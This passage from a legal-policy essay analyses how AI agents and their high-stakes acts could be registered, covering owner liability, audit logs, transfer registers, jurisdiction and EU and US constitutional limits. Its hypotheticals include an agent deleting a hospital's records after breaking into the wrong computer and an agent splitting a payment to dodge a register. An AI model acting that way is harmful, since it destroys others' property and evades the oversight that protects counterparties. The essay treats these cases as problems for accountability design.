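That is a fair answer to a supplier, who can read the AIC's disclosures and demand payment in advance or refuse the deal, but not to a hospital whose records the AI deletes after breaking into the wrong computer. If the loss is $4 million and the AIC has $250,000, the hospital loses at least $3.75 million unless the owner is also liable.

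The draft makes the owner liable for using the AIC for fraud or wilful violations of law, and for letting it do business that the owner knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. It also allows claims over the owner's own conduct, such as careless setup. Jenkins notes that Ann Lipton, who writes for the *Business Law Prof Blog*, doubts that the AIC would protect its owners from liability. If she is right, companies have less reason to form one, but if the protection holds, bystanders bear losses that they could otherwise recover from the owner.

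Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires raised a related concern about the Argentine bill, according to iProfesional: the humans responsible for an AI may spend less on supervising it if they are too far removed from the consequences. Compulsory insurance or a bond would address both problems if the amount depended on how much damage an agent could do to strangers. Delaware's minimum capital requirement could serve the same purpose, but the draft lets the Secretary of State set the amount.

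### Privacy

An identifier that appeared on every transaction could reveal a lot about the person behind an agent, such as which clinic the agent called and what it bought. The workshop scheme uses "pairwise" identifiers, which in identity systems generally means a different identifier for each counterparty, so that two shops cannot combine their records, though the registry could still connect them. Hadfield and colleagues therefore suggest leaving sensitive data with a neutral third party, which would release it only through a legal process after an agent had caused harm. They also warn that ordinary people may have to keep proving they are not AI agents.

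Delaware's draft puts the owner's name on the public record, but that name may not identify the humans involved. The owner can be a limited liability company, and Delaware does not require those to name their owners in public filings. A supplier who looked up an AIC might find only another company. The state would learn more from the application but would keep those records confidential. Arbel and colleagues would require identifiable human owners, which serves claimants better.

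### Agency law and private schemes

The legal scholar Noam Kolt points to agency law, which already applies to AI agents and determines when one party's acts bind another. American lawyers generally treat a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it. The manufacturer that uses a purchasing agent is therefore bound by the orders the agent places, much as under E-SIGN's attribution rule, without any register or new legal person. Hadfield and colleagues accept part of this objection, writing that existing tort, property and company law can hold people to account without giving AIs rights.

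The objection shows that AI agents don't need legal personality to make binding contracts. But agency law helps a supplier only once the supplier knows whose agent it dealt with, and it gives the supplier nobody to sue if the agent had no principal.

Private companies could identify who is responsible for an agent. An online marketplace, for example, could require every agent to carry an identifier and every principal to accept responsibility for it. But Hadfield argues in the 2026 article on legal infrastructure that private schemes do not bind outsiders. A marketplace can enforce its terms against its members, but a fraudster can trade elsewhere, and the hospital with the deleted records never joined a scheme that would give it a claim.

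This is in some tension with the workshop proposal, which Hadfield co-wrote and which would start without legislation, but industry could reasonably build the identifiers first and a legislature could make them compulsory later. Arbel and colleagues also think voluntary adoption will not be enough, whereas Werbach expects legal protections and insurance to attract registrants. Those incentives should attract an honest business that wants insurance, but they will not attract someone who plans to disappear with customers' money.

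A compulsory scheme could make anyone who deploys an unregistered agent personally liable for its contracts and for the damage it does, while keeping the contracts valid. This rule would work only if someone could find the deployer. When no one can, the bank that holds the money or the firm that rents out the computers can more easily require an identifier beforehand than a court can look for one afterwards.

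## Registering single high-stakes actions

An identifier links an AI agent to its owner, but it does not show whether the owner approved a particular payment. The law could address this by requiring a separate entry for each important act. A large transfer, a purchase of shares or a court filing would then take effect only once an authority had recorded it.

Hadfield and colleagues suggest that agents should supply more information before opening bank accounts, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials, much as people need identity papers to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. They do not suggest that these actions would have no legal effect without the information.

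### Before, during or after the act

Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent tries to pay a supplier $600,000. If the law requires the payment to be registered before it is made, the bank must hold the money until it has a receipt from the register. A bank that sends the money without a receipt faces a penalty, but the supplier keeps the payment.

If a manufacturer's payment to a supplier takes legal effect only once it is registered, the money legally belongs to the manufacturer until then, even if it has already reached the supplier's account. If the law only requires the bank to report the payment afterwards, the payment is final immediately. Failure to report it can lead to a fine but does not undo the payment.

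An act's legal effect depends on the register entry only when the entry completes the act. An entry made beforehand can be just as effective in practice if someone, such as the bank, can refuse to proceed without it.

### Land: the entry completes the act

Under section 27 of England's *Land Registration Act 2002*, a transfer of registered land "does not operate at law" until it meets the registration requirements. Until then, a seller who has been paid and has handed over the keys is still the legal owner. The law of 1925 had similar provisions, according to the Act's official notes, *Dispositions of Registered Land*.

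Section 27 delays legal ownership, but the contract of sale still binds the seller during the delay, and English courts treat a buyer who has paid as the owner for many purposes. A rule for AI agents could work the same way, so that a supplier waiting for a register entry could still sue on the contract.

Even a delay in registration can be expensive. Estates Gazette's *A break notice was invalid* describes a 2018 case about a ten-year lease at £219,575 a year. A company took over the lease and gave notice to end it at the halfway point, but the Land Registry had not yet recorded the transfer. The notice was invalid because the previous tenant was still the legal tenant. About £1.1 million of rent remained for the last five years.

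Section 93 of the Act could close this gap. It lets the government require certain electronic transfers to be registered at the moment they take effect, but no government has used the power.

Making an entry decisive also makes mistakes in the register more serious. Under section 58, a person registered as owner holds the legal title even if the transfer was forged, until the register is corrected. The registry compensates many of those who lose out. An AI register would need similar powers to correct entries and a fund to pay for losses, in case a thief hijacked the manufacturer's agent and registered a transfer of the manufacturer's factory.

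### Securities: the report comes afterwards

The Consolidated Audit Trail records orders to buy and sell shares and options across all US exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission required it in 2012 because existing records were not enough to fully explain the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden plunge and recovery in share prices. A broker that fails to report an order may face disciplinary action, but the trade is still valid.

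In the first quarter of 2026 the system received an average of 788 billion events (such as placing or cancelling an order) a day, according to its operator, CAT LLC (2026). The peak was 1.1 trillion. The SEC had planned for 58 billion a day.

The SEC originally expected the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to cost about $55.8 million a year to run, according to Mondaq's *The CAT's Ninth Life*. The first budget for 2025 was $249 million, and savings have since reduced the 2026 budget to $147 million. Over 250 trading days at the first quarter's volume, the 2026 budget comes to about 75 cents per million events. Storing a register of large payments by AI agents would therefore be cheap, but checking each agent's identity and permissions would cost more.

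Regulators see the raw data two trading days after a trade, and a version that links related orders after six. That is too late to stop an agent that is emptying an account, but soon enough to investigate fraud. In 2022, for example, the SEC used the data to uncover a scheme that had made at least $47 million by front-running, which means trading on advance knowledge of someone else's large orders.

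Brokers and exchanges have fought over who pays. In July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, struck down an SEC order that let the exchanges pass all their costs to brokers. Katten's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model* (2025) explains that the court did so partly because the SEC had relied on an outdated economic analysis. The SEC approved a new funding model in March 2026, which a brokers' association and the trading firm Citadel Securities also challenged. In *American Securities Association v. United States Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit declined on 14 July to suspend the new model during the case.

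On 20 November the SEC proposed to take over the system and pay for it with money from Congress. Katten's *Letting The CAT In* (2026) notes that fees on the exchanges would recover this money, and that investors would probably bear some of the cost. The SEC will accept comments for 60 days after the proposal's official publication (SEC, 2026).

The privacy dispute is more relevant to AI. In *NCLA to Federal Court* (2026), the New Civil Liberties Alliance, which represents investors suing the SEC, argues that the system violates investors' constitutional rights by collecting details of all their trades without suspicion of wrongdoing. In its *Order Denying Preliminary Injunction* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas accepted that some factors favoured the investors but found that stopping the system would do overwhelming harm. The lawsuit had been on hold for a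 year when the SEC asked to extend the hold by six months in July 2026.

In January 2026 the SEC ended the reporting of customers' personal information but kept a code for each customer, so regulators can still follow one investor across brokers. A register of companies' AI payments would be sensitive even without names, because the pattern of payments could reveal who supplies whom.

### A record for one action

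This invented record covers the $600,000 payment.

| Field | Example | Use in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | AG-77120-04 | Shows which agent acted |
| Principal | Example Circuits, LLC | Identifies the company that the act may bind |
| Scope of authority | Up to $750,000 per approved supplier; a person must confirm payments over $100,000 | Shows whether the agent exceeded its permission |
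| Act | Payment of invoice 3381 to Example Connectors, Inc. | Prevents reuse of the entry for another payment |
| Value | $600,000 | Shows whether the act needed an entry |
| Time | 12 May 2027, 14:03:22 UTC | Settles the order of competing acts |
| Model version | FM-2027-0412-3 | Lets a court check the model's status that day |
| Human approval | Finance director, 14:01:10 UTC | Shows that a person agreed to this payment |
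| Signatures | Example Circuits and its bank | Makes it hard for either to deny the record |

The register should assign the time itself, because a company or a hacker could backdate a time that the company supplied.

Most of these fields could stay off the public register. The parties would keep the full record and file only its hash, as a developer could with its evaluation reports. They should add a long random number to the record before hashing it. Otherwise a competitor could guess likely suppliers and amounts, hash each combination and look for a match.

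### Who writes the record

Several proposals from 2026 would check and record agents' acts. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes software that sits between an agent and the services it uses. The company signs a mandate listing what the agent may do, with limits on amounts and totals. The mandate also specifies which kinds of act are approved automatically, which need a person's confirmation and which are refused. The software checks every request against the mandate, without using a language model, and logs the result.

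*Before the Tool Call* (2026) defines a similar check, which must block the action if the agent's credentials have expired or the rules are unavailable. Neither check turns the scheme into a licensing system as long as the company writes the rules and the public register accepts any complete entry.

Racioppi's system also lets a company approve an act after the software has refused it. The log adds the approval as a new record and keeps the refusal. This is similar to ratification, a long-standing procedure in agency law by which a company can adopt an act that its agent had no authority to do. The system is unfinished, and its target of adding no more than 5% to the time an ordinary act takes is untested.

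A log that the company controls is weak evidence in a dispute with that company. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service receiving the request sign the record instead. For the $600,000 payment, the bank would sign a receipt, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner could read it, and publish it in a public log.

Each of Figuera's receipts is 467 bytes, and a laptop created one in about 0.45 milliseconds, not counting the time to send it to a real log. Figuera says current adoption is zero because services have no reason to issue receipts. A law that required a receipt before a large payment could go through would give banks a reason to issue them.

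Other designs differ in where they keep the evidence. *Right to History* (2026) uses a log on the owner's machine, while *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) anchors its audit trails on a blockchain.

### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

An append-only log lets its operator add entries but exposes any later change to them. The usual method is a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the entries into one short value, the root.

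Take a log with eight entries, where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values together. To show that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of entry 4 (h₄), the combined hash of entries 1 and 2 (h₁₂) and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8 (h₅₋₈). Anyone with entry 3 can then calculate:

h₃ = H(entry 3)

h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

h₁₋₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

root = H(h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₋₈)

If the result matches the root the operator signed, entry 3 is in the log. Changing even one character of the entry would give a different root.

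The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, or about log₂ n hashes for n entries. Since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, a log with a billion entries needs 30 hashes. At 32 bytes each, these hashes take up 960 bytes. Doubling the log to two billion entries adds 32 bytes.

A second kind of short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. Independent witnesses also need to compare and sign the roots to catch an operator who shows different logs to different people.

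### How browsers use such logs

Certificate Transparency applies this method to website certificates. It was a response to attacks such as the 2011 attack on DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, in which an intruder created a false certificate for Google that let someone spy on users in Iran.

An issuer now sends each new certificate to several public logs before the website uses it. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the certificate within a fixed period, traditionally 24 hours. Chrome, Safari and Firefox reject new public certificates without enough of these timestamps. No statute makes an unlogged certificate void, but a website can hardly use one if its visitors' browsers won't connect.

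Banks could enforce registration of AI payments, as browsers do for website certificates. The register would return a signed timestamp immediately, the bank would then release the money, and the full proof could come later.

The logs record certificates without checking whether they are genuine. They would have accepted the false one for Google, and Google would have had to search them to find it. Searches can also miss entries. Figuera points out that an operator can return only ten of twenty receipts, with a valid proof for each. A court looking for everything an agent did would need a copy of the whole log or the records of several independent logs.

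### Splitting a payment

Suppose the law requires an entry for payments of $500,000 or more. The manufacturer's agent could divide its $600,000 payment into 13 smaller ones and avoid the register. The same problem arises with cash in the United States, where banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and breaking up a transaction to avoid the report is a crime.

The threshold should cover everything a company's agents pay one recipient within, say, 30 days. If they sent $49,000 at a time, the first ten payments would total $490,000 and need no entry. The eleventh would bring the total to $539,000, so the bank would hold that payment until it had a receipt. The first ten should remain valid, because the supplier may already have shipped goods in return.

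Racioppi's mandates can include cumulative limits of this kind, though it is still unresolved how the limits should work when an agent delegates to other agents. The limits also miss payments that a company makes under a different mandate or through a different bank. To catch all such payments, the register would have to collect small ones too, and it would soon resemble the Consolidated Audit Trail, with the same privacy problem. A penalty for deliberately splitting payments would be less intrusive.

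### Two buyers racing to register

Suppose a dishonest seller sells the same warehouse to two companies, both acting through AI agents. The first company pays on Monday but doesn't register. The second, unaware of the first sale, pays and registers on Tuesday. Under section 29 of the English Act, a buyer who has paid and registered generally takes priority over earlier interests that were not on the register. The second company gets the warehouse, and the first has to sue the seller for its money.

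English property buyers can avoid a race to register by making an official search before they complete the purchase. The search gives them priority for 30 business days over anyone who applies later. An AI agent could abuse this system by reserving priority on thousands of properties in a minute, so a register open to agents should charge a deposit for each reservation.

Certificate Transparency does not solve this problem, because a register that decides ownership needs a single official sequence of entries. Certificate Transparency logs need not agree on the order, since one website can have several valid certificates. If two independent logs each recorded a sale of the warehouse to a different buyer, both buyers would have a valid proof of inclusion.

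### An outage at the closing of a deal

A manufacturer's agent might be about to buy a factory for $40 million on a Friday afternoon when the register goes down until Saturday. If the bank's loan offer expires at midnight and the purchase cannot be completed without an entry in the register, the manufacturer may lose both the loan and the factory.

The law could date a registration from its filing instead of its entry in the register. English land law already dates a completed registration back to the buyer's application, so a backup office could accept the filing and issue a signed receipt. But a rival buyer checking the register that evening would not see the sale. The backup office would have to queue all later filings for the same factory behind the first one.

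Court deadlines need a simpler rule. US federal courts extend a deadline if the clerk's office is inaccessible on the last day, and they could do the same when an agent cannot reach the action register.

A company could also have a human officer sign the deal. The registration rule covers only acts by AI agents, so during an outage the manufacturer would buy factories as it did before.

Some acts can continue without a connection if a person has set tight limits in advance. Blycha and colleagues give the example of a search-and-rescue drone that loses contact in the mountains. An onboard chip checks each manoeuvre against the mission's limits, and the drone sends its records when the connection returns. Similarly, a bank could let an agent pay the usual monthly wages during an outage and file the entry afterwards, but not let it pay a new supplier $600,000.

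### Acts that no register can undo

If an agent permanently deletes 40,000 patient records without an entry in the register, a court can declare the deletion void, but the records are still gone. The same is true of publishing a trade secret or switching off a power station.

Actions like these must be registered before they are carried out, and the machine must block any that are not. Blycha and colleagues describe a stronger check for the use of military force, in which the separate control systems of several designated officers must each approve. A hospital could adapt this check so that deleting records required approval from both the hospital and the company storing the data. A hacker who controlled the storage machines could still bypass it.

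Some irreversible actions can be made reversible for a limited time. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes "rollbacks", which void or undo an agent's actions. The storage company could hide the deleted records for 30 days before erasing them, which would give the hospital time to notice a mistake. Chan and colleagues point out that rollbacks are useful even if few organisations adopt them, whereas agent identifiers work only if others recognise them.

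### Matching the entry to the act

Making an action take legal effect only once it is registered suits transfers of rights that already depend on a register, such as transfers of land or of shares in a British company. A buyer of shares becomes a member of the company only when it enters the buyer's name in its register. The authority would only have to add the agent's details to a form that someone already files.

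Court filings also suit this kind of registration, because they already go through an official system. But the court should let people fill in a missing field, since a tenant should not lose a home because an agent left out its model version.

Large payments and irreversible actions are suitable for registration in advance if a bank, laboratory or storage company can refuse to proceed without an entry. If a payment has already gone through without one, the bank should be penalized, but the supplier should keep the money.

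Trades on a stock exchange are better reported afterwards. A buyer may resell the same shares within a second, so cancelling one unrecorded trade could cast doubt on the validity of many later ones.

Ordinary purchase orders are a poor fit for any of these rules because they are numerous and mostly small, and a supplier often cannot tell whether a person or an agent sent one. The circuit-board supplier needs to know that the order binds the manufacturer, and the agent's identifier and contract law can usually establish that without a separate entry for each order.

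## Which states may require registration, and whose law decides its effect

A developer in Hangzhou may sell a model to a manufacturer in Buffalo, which uses it to order connectors from a supplier in Stuttgart. If New York wants the developer to register, it needs the authority to impose that duty. A court separately needs jurisdiction over the developer to hear a case against it, and must decide which country's law determines whether the order is valid. New York could be entitled to require registration while a German court upholds an order placed through the developer's unregistered model.

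### Reaching a provider abroad

International law generally lets a state regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects on its territory, so a foreign developer with local customers has little ground in principle to object to a registration requirement. Whether the requirement applies to that developer depends more on the wording of the statute than on international law.

The rule published by the New York State Senate covers a large frontier developer of any nationality that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model "in whole or in part in New York state". Deploying includes making the model available to a third party, so a Hangzhou developer above the size thresholds probably has to file if it sells access to one manufacturer in Buffalo, even if all its servers are in Asia. A developer that trains and uses its model only in Texas does not have to file, except perhaps if some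 of its engineers work from Manhattan. It is less clear whether the rule covers open models. If the Hangzhou developer posts its weights on a public website and a New Yorker downloads them, it has arguably made the model available in the state, but a court might hesitate to apply the rule because the developer did not target New York.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, covers any provider that places an AI system or general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the provider is. It also covers providers and deployers outside the Union if the system's output is used inside it. For example, if a Chicago firm runs an AI system in Chicago to rank job applicants for a Berlin employer, the Act applies because the employer uses the ranking in Berlin.

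The firm may still have no duty to register. A provider must register a high-risk system before placing it on the market or putting it into service, and the Act defines both in terms of supply or use in the Union. The Chicago firm supplies only a list, not the program that produces it. An authority could argue that ranking applicants for a Berlin client amounts to supplying the system there, but the Act's text favors the firm. The output rule also applies only to AI systems, so a developer that keeps its frontier model out of Europe need not notify the Commission just because a European reads a report the model generated.

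A purchase order is also an output, but buying parts is not on the EU's high-risk list, so the Buffalo manufacturer's agent doesn't have to be registered. If a future law applied the same rule to purchasing agents, it would cover every foreign agent that sent an order to a European supplier.

### Authorised representatives

Under Article 22 of the AI Act, a provider outside the Union must appoint an authorised representative inside it before making a high-risk system available there, which gives European officials someone local to deal with. Article 54 requires the same for general-purpose models, except open-source models that do not pose systemic risk. The representative can be a law firm or a specialist company, so the provider does not have to open its own office.

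For a high-risk system, the representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documents, keeps copies for ten years and answers the authorities' questions. It may also file the database entry for the provider. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the authority why. The provider then cannot lawfully continue selling until it appoints a new representative, and candidates will want to know why the previous one resigned.

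The representative answers to officials, but the AI Act does not make it liable for the provider's contracts, so a supplier cannot sue it over an unpaid invoice. A separate EU directive on product liability, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets an individual harmed by a defective product claim against the authorised representative of a manufacturer outside the Union.

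New York's form requires three contacts, but none of them has to be in the state or even in the United States. A foreign developer's registration may therefore give DIGIT only contacts outside the country.

### Registering as consent to be sued

American courts can normally hear a claim that arises from a company's dealings in their state. If the Hangzhou developer's model leaks an Albany hospital's records, the hospital can probably sue in New York. An Ohio hospital with the same complaint generally can't sue there, because its claim has no connection to New York.

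Registering to do business in a state can expose a company to lawsuits there over events elsewhere. Robert Mallory worked for the railway company Norfolk Southern for nearly twenty years in Ohio and Virginia and later developed cancer, which he blamed on the job (Transnational Litigation Blog, *Mallory Decision Opens New Path for Personal Jurisdiction*, 2023). He sued in Pennsylvania, where the railway had registered to do business. Pennsylvania treats registration as consent to be sued there over anything, and in *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023) the Supreme Court held 5–4 that this does not violate the constitutional right to due process (Cleary Gottlieb, *U.S. Supreme Court Rejects Due Process Challenge to Statute Requiring Out-of-State Corporations*, 2023).

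The justices sent the case back for Pennsylvania's highest court to consider whether the statute puts too heavy a burden on trade between states, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That Due Process Clause Does Not Bar States*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in dissent that states could now "manufacture" consent by relabelling their laws, as Howe (2023) reported in *Court upholds state corporate registration law in major personal jurisdiction case*.

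New York's highest court held in *Aybar v. Aybar* (2021) that registering as a foreign company in the state is not consent to every kind of lawsuit there, and section 1428 contains no consent clause for AI developers. The legislature could add one, which would let the Ohio hospital sue a registered Chinese or Japanese developer in New York.

A broad consent clause would discourage registration, though, because a developer would expose itself to lawsuits from all over the world by filing but would have agreed to nothing if it stayed off the register. Limiting the consent to claims about the registered model's use in the state would remove most of that deterrent.

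The legislature could instead declare that operating a model without registering counts as consent. Barrett's objection is strongest here, because the developer has not signed anything. Congress has broader power to do this than the states. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that treated specified conduct as consent to be sued, relying on the national government's wider powers. A federal AI register could therefore probably reach foreign developers that a state register could not.

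These rules restrict neither the duty to register nor the loss of legal effect. They determine which judges get to apply them.

### Whose law decides whether the order is valid

In the earlier example of the €2 million parts order, the manufacturer is in Buffalo and the supplier is in Stuttgart. Prices have fallen, and the manufacturer wants to get out of the order. Suppose New York has passed a crude statute that voids any order a New York business places through an unregistered AI system, and either side may invoke it. Germany has no such rule.

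The United States and Germany both belong to the UN convention on international sales of goods, which would normally govern delivery and payment. But the convention leaves the validity of a contract to national law, so a judge still has to choose between New York's law and Germany's.

A German court would apply the EU's Rome I Regulation, which lets the parties choose the governing law. If they choose none, a sale of goods falls under the law of the seller's country. The governing law also decides whether the contract is valid. The supplier is in Stuttgart, so German law applies and the order is valid.

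The manufacturer could then turn to Article 9, which deals with overriding mandatory provisions. These are rules that a country regards as so crucial to its public interests, such as its political or economic organisation, that they apply whatever law governs the contract. A court always applies its own country's rules of this kind. It may also give effect to those of the country where the contract must be performed, but only if those rules make performance unlawful.

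New York's statute would have trouble meeting that condition, even if the supplier had to deliver in Buffalo, because it forbids placing an order through an unregistered system but not delivering the connectors or paying for them. Some lawyers read "unlawful" more widely, to include rules that cancel a contract. Even then, the German judge could still decline to apply the statute and would have to consider the consequences, mainly a windfall for the party that broke the rule.

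The EU's highest court has kept this exception narrow. In *Nikiforidis* (2016), Greece had cut the pay of a teacher who worked at a Greek school in Nuremberg under a contract governed by German law. The court held that German judges could not apply Greece's austerity laws as mandatory rules if the contract was not performed in Greece. They could at most take those laws into account as facts, if German law allowed it.

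A New York judge would start from New York's own statute. If the legislature had made it cover every order by a New York business, whatever law the parties chose, the judge would have to apply it, and the order would not bind the manufacturer. The table adds the reverse case, in which only Germany requires registration, and assumes that the parties chose no law.

| Who requires registration | Where the case is heard | Likely result |
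|---|---|---|
| New York only | Germany | The order stands under German law |
| New York only | New York | The order fails if the statute clearly covers it |
| Germany only | Germany | The order fails if the German statute covers foreign buyers |
| Germany only | New York | The order probably stands, especially if delivery is in Buffalo |

The outcome depends on which party sues first and in which court, which is a poor way to decide a dispute over a €2 million contract. A careful statute would state which parties it covers and whether it overrides a choice of foreign law. It should cover only businesses established in the country that requires registration. In the third case, a German rule that also covered foreign businesses would make a Stuttgart supplier lose an order because a buyer in Buffalo had not registered in Berlin.

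### A developer that picks its own court

The rule recommended earlier, under which an unregistered developer cannot enforce its own supply contract, has a different gap because developers write their own standard terms, which usually specify the governing law and the court that will hear disputes.

Suppose the hospital group with the $30 million contract is in Albany. An unregistered developer in California has chosen California law and courts, and sues there for $10 million. A New York judge might refuse to apply California law, on the ground that the registration rule is a fundamental policy of New York. A judge in San Francisco would have much less reason to refuse and would probably order the hospitals to pay.

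The developer could then take the judgment to Albany, and New York would have to enforce it, because the US Constitution requires each state to give full faith and credit to other states' judgments. In *Fauntleroy v. Lum* (1908), a man won a judgment in Missouri on a cotton-futures deal that Mississippi law treated as illegal gambling. The Supreme Court held that Mississippi had to enforce the judgment anyway.

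Because of this gap, a state acting alone cannot rely on loss of effect as a sanction. DIGIT can still impose New York's fine, whatever the contract says. Congress could close the gap, since a federal rule would also bind the judge in San Francisco.

### Italy's register of online platforms

Italy has already tried a register much like New York's. Under rules of 2020 and 2021, search engines and online platforms had to join a list kept by the communications regulator, describe their organisation, capital structure and finances, and contribute to the regulator's running costs. A company that refused risked a large fine based on its turnover, according to White & Case's *Cutting Through Complexity*. Airbnb, Google, Amazon and a holiday-rentals company, operating from Ireland or Luxembourg, challenged the rules.

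On 30 May 2024 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled for the companies. According to its summary of the judgments, *E-commerce* (2024), a member state may not impose additional obligations on an online provider established in another member state. The 2000 directive on electronic commerce leaves supervision mainly to the provider's home country. Another country may act against a particular service for reasons such as public security or consumer protection, after following a notification procedure, but Italy's general rule covered a whole class of companies.

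Italy said it was implementing an EU regulation on fairness towards businesses that sell through platforms, but the court did not accept that this regulation justified the register.

This limit prevents a member state from requiring registration at all, so the state cannot penalize a failure to register either. France, for example, could not require a company that serves France from Dublin to join a French register of chatbots. The AI Act is a further obstacle because it is meant to replace separate national conditions for the systems it covers. Neither rule restricts the EU-wide database that the AI Act itself creates.

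The home-country rule protects providers in one EU member state from the laws of another, so an American developer can use it only by providing the service through a subsidiary in a member state, such as Ireland. Expedia, which also sued, is established in the United States and objected only to the duty to supply information, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar* (2024).

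### When only the sanction breaks EU law

The same court has sometimes allowed a country to keep a register while forbidding it from invalidating contracts because an agent is unregistered. Barbara Bellone worked in Italy as a commercial agent for Yokohama, a tyre company, and claimed money when the relationship ended. Yokohama replied that the contract was void because she was not on Italy's register of agents. In *Bellone v Yokohama* (1998), the court held that an EU directive on commercial agents prevented Italy from making the contract's validity depend on registration. The only condition of validity the directive let countries impose was that the contract be in writing.

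In *Caprini* (2003) the court then confirmed that Italy could go on requiring agents to register, as long as a missing entry did not affect their contracts. The ruling doesn't ban the same sanction for AI systems, because the directive covers only self-employed human or corporate agents who arrange sales of goods. But it is a direct precedent for cases where EU law already lists the conditions for a valid contract and a national legislature adds registration to them.

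The electronic commerce directive contains a weaker limit, similar to E-SIGN's. Member states may not deprive contracts of legal effect because the parties made them electronically. A rule about a missing registration would probably be permitted, for the same reasons as under E-SIGN.

A contract can also remain enforceable despite a breach of a registration rule if the state adopted the rule improperly. In *Unilever Italia v Central Food* (2000), a buyer refused to pay for olive oil because the labels broke a new Italian rule. Italy had adopted the rule without observing the waiting period that EU law requires for technical regulations. The EU Court of Justice held that the Italian judge had to disregard the rule, even though both parties were private companies, so the buyer could not rely on it to avoid payment. Courts could likewise have to disregard an AI registration rule in contract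 disputes if an EU country had failed to notify the European Commission of it.

### American states and trade across their borders

Two Supreme Court cases show the limits on a state's power to close its courts to unregistered companies. In *Eli Lilly v. Sav-On-Drugs* (1961), an Indiana drug maker sued a New Jersey retailer without having registered in New Jersey. The Court let New Jersey bar the suit because Lilly was doing business inside the state as well as shipping goods into it. Lilly had an office in Newark and 18 employees who promoted its drugs to local doctors and pharmacists.

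In *Allenberg Cotton v. Pittman* (1974), a Mississippi farmer refused to deliver a crop he had agreed to sell to a Memphis merchant. Mississippi's courts threw out the merchant's claim because the merchant had not registered in the state. The Supreme Court reversed the decision, holding that refusing to enforce contracts made for interstate or foreign trade was "repugnant to the Commerce Clause", the part of the Constitution that gives Congress power over such trade.

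Barring unregistered developers from suing would work best against companies that are already easy to find. A developer with a sales office in Manhattan is closer to Eli Lilly, and a state could probably make it register before it sued. A developer that serves New York over the internet from California or Hangzhou, without local staff, is closer to the cotton merchant, and New York could not safely bar it from suing an Albany customer.

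New York could argue that those cases concerned general business registration and that a register of dangerous technology serves a stronger purpose. The argument is reasonable but untested. A rule that voided the contracts would probably be harder to defend than one that only delayed the lawsuit, because the developer could not fix the problem by registering late.

Courts apply an easier test to the duty to register, which is backed by a fine. They ask whether a neutral state law burdens interstate trade far more than its local benefits justify. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farmers affected were in other states. Registration requires only a short form every two years, which is a much smaller burden than rebuilding a pig farm.

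E-SIGN likewise restricts only the sanction and does not affect a state's power to keep a register.

### Registration as compelled speech

American technology companies often challenge disclosure laws as compelled speech. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a state may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and isn't unduly burdensome. A requirement to disclose a name and address easily meets this test, and a requirement to disclose a list of owners should too.

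Confidential filings are even less vulnerable to free-speech challenges. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court rejected an investment manager's claim that requiring it to report its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission violated its freedom of speech. The court treated a report to the agency alone as an ordinary part of regulation.

A registration requirement can run into legal trouble when it makes developers publish their opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), another appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and extremism. A register that made developers publish a rating of their own model's danger to humanity would invite a similar lawsuit. New York's disclosure statement has no such field, but the safety frameworks that developers must publish are more open to this kind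 of challenge.

New York politicians already take these objections seriously. In November 2026 Governor Hochul vetoed a bill that would have required every generative AI service to warn users that its output may be inaccurate. She wrote that applying it regardless of context might "present constitutional and pragmatic challenges", according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). The legislature had passed the bill almost unanimously, and Netflix and trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it.

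A successful free-speech challenge would remove the challenged field from the form. The state could no longer fine a developer or cancel its contracts for leaving that field blank, but the rest of the register would remain in force. A developer with no presence in the United States might not be able to bring the challenge, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

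### Trade agreements

Some trade agreements forbid countries from requiring foreign service suppliers to have a local office. Under the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020, none of the three may require a supplier from the others to maintain a representative office or live in the country as a condition of serving customers across the border. The trade agreement between the EU and the United Kingdom contains a similar clause, and also forbids either side from requiring prior authorisation for a service solely because the supplier provides it online.

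A register of frontier models should not breach the ban on prior authorisation if the duty to register depends on computing power or use and applies equally to local developers. The risk of a breach grows if officials can reject a complete form, because the register then works as a licence.

The office clause comes closer to covering the EU's requirement of an authorised representative. A British developer could complain that it must have somebody in the Union before it can sell there. The EU would answer that hiring a law firm in Dublin is different from opening a business there. The agreement's wording seems to support the EU, because it refers to the supplier's own enterprise or residence, though the burden on a small developer may be much the same. New York doesn't require developers to have an office in the state, though they must list any they do have.

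Neither agreement would help the Buffalo manufacturer escape its order. Under the US law implementing the North American agreement, only the federal government can ask a court to strike down a state law for violating it. Companies generally cannot rely on the EU–UK agreement directly in court either. Trade law can put pressure on a government to change its registration duty, but it does not give a party to a private contract any new way to attack or defend the contract.

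### Federal attempts to displace state AI laws

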